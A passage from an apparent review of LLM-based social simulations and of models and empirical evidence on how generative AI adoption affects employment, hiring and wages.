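Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much small choices in setting up a simulation affect its results in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. In their main experiment, two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both do better if they cooperate but each gains by betraying the other. The researchers told every agent to be strategic and maximise its payoff, but varied whether the instruction was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

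With GPT-5.2, agents given the bullet points cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the paragraph, in 30 runs of each. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test of DeepSeek alone would have suggested that formatting hardly matters. Describing the game in moral terms also raised cooperation, but changing the format of the agents' memory made little difference.

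They also simulated 100 social-media users with fixed opinions. Doubling the number of recommended posts from 5 to 10 raised the share of interactions between like-minded users from 54% to 57%, while the length of agents' memory had no significant effect. The effect of feed length is not a fault in the simulation, because real platforms differ in this way. An effect from rewording a persona would be a fault, because the rewording changes nothing in the simulated world.

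Ye and colleagues propose audits that vary the wording of prompts separately from the design of the simulation, with stricter standards for claims about policy than for exploratory work. They answer the objection that every method is sensitive to something by noting that other fields have routines for handling such sensitivity. The number of runs required is a more serious obstacle. Testing every combination of three persona formats, three wordings of the instructions, four language models and 30 seeds takes 1,080 runs. A modeller can reduce this number by first testing the wording most relevant to the claim, such as the description of a manager's attitude to risk in a study of adoption.

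Changing the language model can affect results as much as changing the prompt. In Hu and colleagues' study, the wage ratio ended at 7.66 with GLM-4-Flash, 8.78 with Qwen3, 9.49 with Llama 3.1 and 9.82 with DeepSeek-V4. The ratio rose with every model, but almost twice as much with DeepSeek as with GLM. Companies also update or withdraw models, so a study may be impossible to repeat. Yuan and colleagues reduce this risk by using a downloadable model, recording its exact version and keeping every prompt and reply.

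The easiest check is to repeat an identical set-up. Qi and colleagues' practical managers ended at 50% adoption in one test and 35% in another, though both tests used 20 firms, the same prompt and the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are). Any effect smaller than that 15-point gap could be noise.

### Agents that are too alike

A language model can reproduce the average person and still miss how much people differ. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, cite evidence that language-model actors vary too little. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) argues that an agent standing in for an individual needs that person's own preferences and beliefs, not those of an average person.

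Too little variety among simulated agents can reverse a model's result about diffusion. In Granovetter's crowd, slightly narrowing the spread of thresholds stalled adoption that would otherwise have reached everyone. Simulated firms whose opinions are right on average but slightly too similar could therefore reject a technology that real firms would adopt.

Hu and colleagues' subsidy experiment may be an example. They offered simulated workers earning less than 80,000 yuan a subsidy of 3,000 yuan for training in AI skills, and between 93% and 97% of those eligible took part each year. A real training programme is unlikely to reach that rate, because some people have no time, don't hear about it or doubt that it will help. Across the whole simulation, the subsidy led to 547 more attempts to upgrade but only 134 more successes.

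A modeller can check whether the agents' answers vary too little by putting the same question to the agents and to real people with the same characteristics, then comparing the spread of answers within each group as well as the averages. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because it adds noise without giving agents different circumstances. When Qi and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the number of distinct reasons that firms gave grew from 39 to 86, but adoption showed no clear trend.

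### Knowledge of the outcome from training data

A language model's training data may also cover the period it is simulating. Li and colleagues tested EconAgent by adding a sentence to the prompts for March 2020 onwards, saying that the US government had declared a national emergency over Covid-19. Simulated unemployment surged, as actual unemployment had. But the training data of GPT-3.5, the language model they used, covered the spring of 2020, so the experiment can't show whether the model responded realistically to an emergency or reproduced what happened that year.

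This contamination undermines the usual test on hold-out data, because a modeller who keeps figures out of the calibration cannot remove them from a language model that someone else has trained. Even if the training text lacks those figures, it contains economics textbooks and many predictions about AI and jobs. Agents that express anxiety about automation may be repeating those predictions.

A first check is to remove dates and names from the prompt, although other details can still reveal the period. Larooij and Törnberg mention a simulation of historical wars in which researchers compared results with the countries' identities hidden and revealed. A stricter test is to change the history. If the prompt says that the emergency ended after two weeks and unemployment still follows the real path of 2020, the agents are probably reproducing that path from the training data. The cleanest test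 uses events that happened after the training data end, but it covers only a short period, which shrinks whenever the modeller switches to a newer language model.

### Hybrid designs and evidence from people

Most of these faults are easier to control if the language model makes only a few of the decisions. Dave and colleagues simulate the market for AI models and the benchmarks that rank them. A language model chooses the strategies of companies, funders and a regulator, while written rules determine market shares, benchmark scores and consumers' choices. Their program can also replace the language model with simple rules, which shows how much of a result comes from the market's structure. Yuan and colleagues likewise built a matched version of their simulation, with the same firms, contracts and risks but explicit rules for every decision.

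*LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (2026) limits the language model further, to helping design behaviour and scenarios before the simulation starts. The modellers turn the language model's suggestions into explicit inputs they can check, and a calibrated rule-based model runs the simulation.

This approach also makes extensive testing practical. Yuan and colleagues' six main runs needed about 263,000 replies from the language model, or 44,000 per run. A Sobol analysis with eight parameters can take 300,000 runs, or 13 billion replies at that rate. Suppose a labour market model has 12 combinations of occupation and exposure, four age groups and four income bands, giving 192 types of worker. A modeller could ask the language model 50 times about each type, for a total of 9,600 replies, store the frequencies in a table and then run the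 simulation as often as necessary. However, agents can no longer respond to a situation missing from the table.

A table of frequencies is also easy to compare with evidence from people. Researchers can check the simulated share of each group that would retrain against surveys, and the language model should beat a simple regression on the same characteristics. For policy, predicting how behaviour responds to a change matters more than predicting its level. If 30% of managers in an experiment buy a tool at $500 and 60% at $250, simulated managers who buy at rates of 43% and 48% have almost the right average but would badly understate the effect of a subsidy. The experiment should be new or unpublished, because the results of a famous one may be in the language model's training data.

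## Modelling the adoption of generative AI

A simulation of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images) needs figures for how fast the technology spreads and how it changes work, whether the simulated agents follow written rules or consult a language model. Economists have published many such figures since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but most measure something slightly different from what a simulation needs.

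### Exposure is not adoption

Exposure scores are the easiest figures to get because they cover nearly every occupation. A widely used score by Eloundou and colleagues is the share of an occupation's tasks that people could finish in half the time or less with a language model, counting tasks that would also need extra software at half weight. Such scores leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and when firms use AI for a task, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in their review, *AI and jobs*.

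Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, compared exposure scores with actual use in a survey of about 25,000 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Across groups of occupations, each additional point of exposure was associated with an adoption rate 0.55 points higher. Managers used AI more than their score predicted, and office and administrative staff used it less. A model that sets adoption equal to exposure would therefore overstate both AI use in clerical jobs and the number of clerks displaced.

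The link between exposure and adoption also differs between countries. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them from the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI for their job, but the share ranged from under 3% to about 25% across countries. Exposure predicted use more strongly among graduates, people who do abstract work and people with a say in workplace decisions, and in countries where more workers regularly use computers. A modeller should therefore use surveyed adoption rates for each occupation and country where they exist, and exposure scores only to fill the gaps.

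Exposure scores also go out of date. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, had language models rate the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from firms advertising fewer exposed jobs, and 39.5% came from changes in the tasks within similar jobs. O*NET, the US database of occupations behind most exposure scores, updates each occupation only about every five years. A model with fixed scores would miss the changes in tasks and might attribute all the adjustment to hiring.

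### Users, firms and hours

Hartley and colleagues put adoption among US workers in the mid-to-high 30% range at the end of 2025, and the median user spent five hours a week using generative AI. If 37% of workers use it for five hours of a 40-hour week, AI is involved in 4.6% of all working hours. This is within the range of 4.1% to 6.3% that *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports from other surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026. A modeller who assumed that AI assists 37% of work because 37% of workers use it would overstate its use eightfold.

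Surveys of firms can give different adoption rates from surveys of workers. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accountants, software developers and teachers. About 43% of employers encouraged the use of chatbots. Where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, 41% of workers had still used a chatbot at work, and 7% did so every day. Where employers offered all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so every day. A survey of managers might record the workplaces that offered none of the three as non-adopters.

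*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) measures adoption by the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, which would miss an accountant who simply starts using ChatGPT. A model has to separate employers' provision of a tool from employees' use of it, so the modeller should compare each with a survey that measured the same thing.

### A technology that changes during the simulation

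Generative AI has changed a great deal since 2022. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measures its use with data from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The paper counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and classes a token as agentic if the model ended its response by calling another program, for example to run code or edit a file. Agentic tokens made up 0.3% of the total in January 2025, 8.5% that September and 76.8% in September 2026, while the total grew more than 200-fold.

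Token counts overstate the change in how people work, because an agent uses many more tokens per request. In a sample from June to October 2026, agent and coding tasks accounted for two-thirds of tokens but only about a quarter of requests, based on the average request sizes that Borri and colleagues report. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's tokens. Even so, a simulation fitted to data from 2023 and 2024 describes a chatbot that answers questions, while its users in 2026 would have a system that carries out whole tasks. The time saved per hour of use therefore changes over time, and the ceiling on adoption, which early data cannot identify even when it is fixed, may rise. It is better to enter AI's capability as a scenario that changes over time than to estimate one value for the whole period.

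The new work that AI creates is even harder to model, because there is almost no record of it. The review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues found no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations. In the occupational mobility network, an occupation that did not exist when the data were collected has no links, so simulated workers cannot move into it.

In early evidence from Humlum and Vestergaard, about 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, and roughly 17% where it actively promoted them. Around a third of these tasks involved checking AI output or compliance, and a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, largely from dealing with students' use of AI. Henseke, using earlier data, found no clear effect of adoption on the tasks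 in people's jobs. Neither study measured how many hours the new tasks take, so a modeller has to try a range of values. If AI saves 2% of hours and new tasks take up half of the saved time, the hours needed fall by only 1%.

Modellers also have no completed case of generative AI adoption on which to test a model. They can check a model's structure on an older technology, such as the personal computer, but data on computers cannot show how quickly firms will hand tasks to AI agents. The comparison is still useful as a warning about wage gaps. Computer users in the 1980s earned more than other workers. Similarly, Danish chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but that whole gap existed before chatbots did. A model calibrated to it would wrongly attribute the higher pay to AI.

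*Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, notes that past estimates depend on the institutions and technology of their time, whereas simulated workers can be placed in future conditions. For now, it regards such simulations as a complement to other methods, useful for generating and stress-testing hypotheses. The simulations can be tested directly only against what has happened since late 2022.

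### Denmark: rapid uptake, no change in pay

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to monthly tax records up to December 2024. They compared how the earnings of chatbot users and non-users changed after November 2022, which removes any pay gap that already existed. The estimates centred on zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. The same held for daily users, for people who said they saved more than an hour a day, and for users at workplaces with encouragement, tools and training. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not differ from others in hiring or dismissals.

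Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the hours they worked in their latest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few users switched to move the average. It is unclear whether chatbots helped them switch or people who had just switched found chatbots especially helpful.

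Comparing users with non-users cannot show an effect that is the same for both groups, which Humlum and Vestergaard call the "missing intercept". They argue that this effect is small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of total hours and earnings in Denmark.

### How much displacement the null results allow

Several American studies have also found no clear decline in employment in exposed occupations. Such a null result may mean that there was no effect, or that the data were too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen work out which effects the data rule out. They assume that

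change in log employment = −q × AI's share of working time

in each occupation. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for every hour in which they use AI. If firms turned all of that saved time into job cuts, q would be 0.36, which Meng and Chen call full conversion.

They re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale of more and less exposed occupations, using US household survey data from early 2022 to early 2026. The 95% confidence interval for q runs from −0.58 to 0.39. For an occupation that uses AI for 10% of its hours, this is between a 6% rise and a 3.8% fall in employment, relative to an occupation that does not use AI. Full conversion would mean a 3.5% fall, so the null result does not exclude it. A second comparison, based on a study by Bharat Chandar, gave an upper bound of 0.45, which is also above the benchmark of 0.35.

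The bounds assume that all occupations respond alike and that hours of AI use are proportional to measured task use. Meng and Chen disclose that they chose several settings after seeing the results. One variant of the Budget Lab comparison appeared to rule out full conversion when they resampled the data 499 times, but after almost two million resamples the bound was 0.385 and full conversion was no longer ruled out.

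### AI agents and job postings

Borri and colleagues studied what happened when AI agents improved. They estimated each company's exposure by measuring, over 26-week periods, whether its shares tended to beat the market in weeks when agentic token use grew unusually fast. They then matched 1,784 listed US companies to 34.8 million job advertisements.

A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. A sharper test used the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent from Anthropic. Exposure measured just before the release predicted 4.73% lower growth over the following six months. In the months before the release, more and less exposed companies did not differ significantly.

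The slowdown was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not fall. Over the six months, job postings rose by about 1% at the least exposed quarter of companies and fell by about 6% at the most exposed quarter. After nine months, postings were up 7% at the least exposed companies and down 1% at the most exposed, so most of the gap came from growth at the least exposed companies.

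Share prices measure exposure indirectly, because they reflect what investors expect. Some other difference between companies may explain both the price movements and the hiring. Borri and colleagues checked the measure against company filings and found that more exposed companies were more likely to mention AI agents later, but a company may mention agents because it sells them. The evidence for an effect on hiring is fairly strong, particularly because of its timing, but it covers only listed companies and compares them with each other, so it does not show how many jobs the whole economy lost.

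### How the findings can all hold

The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents made up a notable share of use, so they are evidence about chatbots. The slowdown at the American companies followed a release nine months later and is evidence about agents.

The studies also measure different things, such as job postings and employment. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 20 of whom leave each month and are normally replaced. If it hires 4.73% fewer people for six months, it ends up with about six fewer employees, a drop of 0.6%. Job postings would show a clear decline, but an employment study that can only detect effects above 2% would not detect the drop.

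Effects on a small group are hard to see in an average for the same reason. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in the August 2026 version of a study of US payroll records, report a 19% gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. If such workers make up 8% of the staff, a 19% fall in their number reduces the total by only 1.5%.

Ahn and Carollo also found fewer hires and unchanged layoffs in US data. Since the arrival of language models, the job-finding rate has fallen more for workers with high exposure and adoption than for others, while job-loss rates have hardly diverged. They estimate that the natural rate of unemployment, the level that remains when the business cycle is neutral, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points, with considerable uncertainty. In a market where 2% of jobs end and 38% of job seekers find work each month, a fall in the job-finding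 rate to about 36.5% would produce that rise. A model that reaches the same unemployment rate through layoffs would therefore have the wrong mechanism.

Employment of young Danes in exposed occupations has also fallen in relative terms, but equally at workplaces that encourage chatbots and at those that don't. This may mean that AI is not the cause. Meng and Chen cite similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, and an estimate by Tucker that monetary policy explains up to a quarter of a recent decline in the United States. Alternatively, firms may hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they use it yet. A modeller can represent this by making hiring depend on expected AI capability as well as current use, and should run the model with and without that rule.

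Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on postings or layoffs in exposed occupations. They compared occupations, whereas Borri and colleagues compared companies, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict each other. If two companies both employ accountants and only one uses agents, comparing accountants with nurses would average the two companies together. Occupational exposure scores predicted hiring poorly in the company data.

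### Project Iceberg

Project Iceberg, described in *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), is the largest simulation of AI and work by number of agents. It represents 151 million US workers in 923 occupations and about 3,000 counties, along with more than 13,000 AI tools, and runs on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

The index is the share of wages paid for skills that AI tools could perform. A language model matched tools to skills, and people reviewed the matches. If AI tools can perform skills that make up a fifth of a $60,000 job, the job contributes $12,000 to the exposed wages. The national index is 2.2% when it covers only computing and technology occupations, where AI use is concentrated, and 11.7% when it also includes administrative, financial and professional work. Chopra and colleagues state that the index does not predict job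 losses or the pace of adoption. They count a skill as exposed if AI has performed it in at least one context, so the index is an upper limit on what the catalogued tools can do.

The index is a weighted average, so a table with one row per occupation and county, weighted by the number of workers, gives these same percentages without simulating 151 million separate agents. No agent loses a job, applies for another one or reacts to a competitor, so no result is emergent. Chopra and colleagues leave simulations of adoption to future work. Simulating separate agents will affect the results once workers compete for the same vacancies.

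Chopra and colleagues report two validation tests. One checks whether people move between occupations with similar skills, and the reported result is 85%. The text describes this figure as the share of common career moves that join similar occupations, but a caption describes it as the share of similar pairs that match real moves. These are different tests, and a model can pass the first by calling many occupations similar. The skill profiles and the career moves both come from O*NET, so they are not fully independent.

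In the other test, they sorted states into three groups by the index and by how much their residents use Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The groups matched for 69% of states. Assigning states at random to groups of the same sizes would match about 37%, so the agreement is better than chance but moderate. More importantly, this test used the 2.2% index for technology jobs. No comparison with actual use supports the 11.7% figure, which covers most of the exposed work. *Position* describes an earlier simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers that Chopra and others built and checked against census and labour statistics. Checking Iceberg against employment after 2022 in the same way would be a much better test.

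### Aparicio and Costa's model

Aparicio and Costa (2026), in *Agent-Based Model for Predicting the Impact of Generative AI*, simulate people who acquire education and skills, businesses that adopt AI, and a government that regulates it. They run 100,000 agents for 1,000 steps, 100 times. The two equations that matter most for jobs are

rate of change of A = γ × (1 − A) × S

labour demand = γ × (1 − A)

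where A is the level of AI adoption, S is the level of skills and γ is how fast businesses learn. As long as people have skills, adoption rises towards 100% and labour demand falls towards zero. AI's price and what customers buy play no part. With S at 0.7 and γ at 0.02, for example, adoption reaches half after about 50 steps, and after 1,000 steps labour demand is less than a millionth of its starting value.

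Employment in the published runs falls and then levels off. Aparicio and Costa suggest that it levels off because a threshold parameter stops it from falling too low. Both the fall and the levelling off are therefore assumptions, not evidence about AI. The published equation for employment has an upper limit but no floor, so programming it as written would produce a different chart.

Businesses that learn faster also demand more labour at the start, because γ appears in both equations. That seems to be an accident of the notation. Regulation rises with adoption, but no equation includes an effect of regulation on adoption, so the model can't show what regulation would do. The agents hardly interact, so simulating many of them mainly averages out random differences in how fast they learn.

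Aparicio and Costa recommend retraining programmes, new school curricula and flexible regulation, although they have not calibrated the model to data and name this as future work. These may be good ideas, but the simulation does not support them. Before it could, Aparicio and Costa would have to make labour demand depend on prices and sales, because Fofanah found that the elasticity of demand determines how many workers AI displaces.

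### What equilibrium models offer instead

Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, study generative AI with an equilibrium model of Australia that has 45 industries and 97 occupations. As in the simple task model, firms do each task in the cheapest way, but they can choose between a person, a person with AI, and equipment and AI without a person. Suppose a report costs $400 when a person writes it alone, $260 when a person writes it with AI and $300 when the firm automates it. The firm has a person write it with AI, and switches to automation only if its cost falls below $260.

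In the main simulation, generative AI raises Australia's GDP by 29.8% over roughly two decades. Consumption rises by only 16.2%, because firms must invest more to equip the automated tasks. People do 46.7% of their former tasks with AI, and firms automate another 9.1%. Clerical, administrative and sales jobs shrink, while most blue-collar occupations grow.

A rise of 29.8% over 20 years is about 1.3% a year, and Lennox and Dixon attribute about a third of it directly to more productive tasks. Other economists have used different methods to estimate the productivity gain over a decade. Acemoglu estimates 0.66% in total, Aghion and Bunel about 0.68% a year, and the OECD 0.4% to 1.3% a year for Britain and the United States. Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI affects and how large the gains are for each task. In Lennox and Dixon's model, for example, the GDP gain roughly doubles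 if they assume that more tasks have very large gains.

Their model shares a weakness with many agent-based models: its headline number depends heavily on an uncertain input. But that input is easier to identify, and the model's accounts of wages, capital and trade are consistent. Like the simple task model, it rules out unemployment through its closure and does not model the transition from the old economy to the new one. It also leaves out new tasks.

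| Model | Adoption | Unemployment | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues | None yet | None yet | Wages, skills, AI tools |
| Aparicio and Costa | Always approaches 100% | Follows from assumed fall in labour demand | None |
| Lennox and Dixon | Firms choose the cheapest method | Ruled out | Industry accounts, exposure scores |

None of the three models can predict how many clerks will be out of work in 2028. Lennox and Dixon's model is by far the most useful for the long-run mix of occupations. An agent-based model could use its end state as one possible outcome and simulate how workers reach it.

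### Starting the model in 2022

For the transition itself, a defensible approach is to start the simulation before ChatGPT existed and make it live through the years for which there is evidence:

1. Set up workers, vacancies and occupations as they were in the autumn of 2022, and estimate the ordinary rates of job loss and hiring from earlier data. Run the model without AI for 2015 to 2019 and check that exposed occupations show no spurious effect.
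2. Feed in the observed hours of AI use by occupation instead of simulating the decision to adopt. Any error in the results then comes from how adoption affects jobs, and the adoption rules take over only after the last observation.
3. Draw many sets of values for the unknown parameters, such as how much of the saved time firms put to use, how strongly demand responds to prices, and how many hours new tasks take.
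4. Treat the simulated data as the researchers treated the real data. For Denmark, that means comparing users with non-users, so that the model has the same missing intercept.
5. Reject every set of values that breaks the bounds, and report the results of all the others.

The bounds on displacement reject surprisingly little so far. Let k be the share of saved time that firms put to use and ε the price elasticity of demand. If labour is the only cost and firms pass on the savings, then for small savings

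q = 0.36 × k × (1 − ε)

If k is 1 and demand does not respond, q is 0.36, just below the upper bound of 0.39. No combination with k between 0 and 1 puts q above the bound unless AI displaces more work than users say it saves. At the other end, when k is 1, an elasticity above about 2.6 is inconsistent with the data, because employment in exposed occupations would have grown too much.

The table shows what the surviving range of q, from −0.58 to 0.39, implies for employment in one occupation, relative to an occupation that does not use AI. The last two columns assume that agents save twice as much time per hour of use as in the survey years.

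| AI's share of working hours | Largest fall | Largest rise | Largest fall, doubled saving | Largest rise, doubled saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | −2% | +4% | −5% | +7% |
| 20% | −8% | +12% | −14% | +26% |
| 50% | −18% | +34% | −32% | +79% |

A range from −32% to +79% is too wide for planning the number of training places. But a modeller can ask whether a policy, such as a subsidy for hiring young workers, reduces unemployment in nearly all the surviving versions. A finding that it does would hold only if people don't change their rules in response to the policy, and Lucas warned that they may.

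Evidence on hiring can narrow the range further. A surviving version also has to reproduce a fall in hiring, mostly of non-senior staff, without a rise in layoffs. The modeller could calibrate the model to data up to August 2025 and test it on the slowdown that followed the release of Claude Code 2.0. Simulated companies have no share price, so the modeller would have to rank them by their later use of agents, which makes the comparison approximate. If the model passes only when AI's capability increases in autumn 2025, this supports treating capability as an input that changes over time.

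### Data that would narrow the range

Meng and Chen ask for statistics on hours of AI use in each occupation, published with employment data for the same groups of workers. To calculate their bound of 0.39, they currently assume that those hours are proportional to task use. If workers in some occupations use AI much more than their task scores suggest, the true bound may be considerably higher or lower.

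Larger employment samples would also help, but slowly. The Budget Lab comparison has a point estimate of −0.10 and an upper bound of 0.39. To rule out firms turning half or more of the saved time into job cuts, the upper bound would have to fall to 0.18. That would take about three times as much independent data if the point estimate stayed the same. Wider use of AI would lower the bound faster. If AI's share of working time doubled and the employment estimate and its precision stayed the same, the bound would halve to about 0.2. The test should therefore be repeated every year.

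Linked records like Denmark's are the best existing source on individual workers, but their published results end in 2024 and cover chatbots. An update through 2026 that records the use of agents separately would show whether the slowdown in American job postings has reached employment and pay. It should also record how many hours workers spend on new tasks, not just how many workers have them, so that this time can be compared with the hours saved.

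Employment data alone cannot separate k from ε. For example, q is 0.18 if firms use all the saved time and demand has an elasticity of 0.5, and also if firms use half the saved time and demand does not respond to price. In an occupation that uses AI for 20% of its hours, output would rise by about 4% in the first case and not at all in the second. Statistics on prices and output in the industries that use AI most would distinguish the two cases. The difference matters for forecasts because firms in the second case could still use the other half of the saved time, which would double the job losses.
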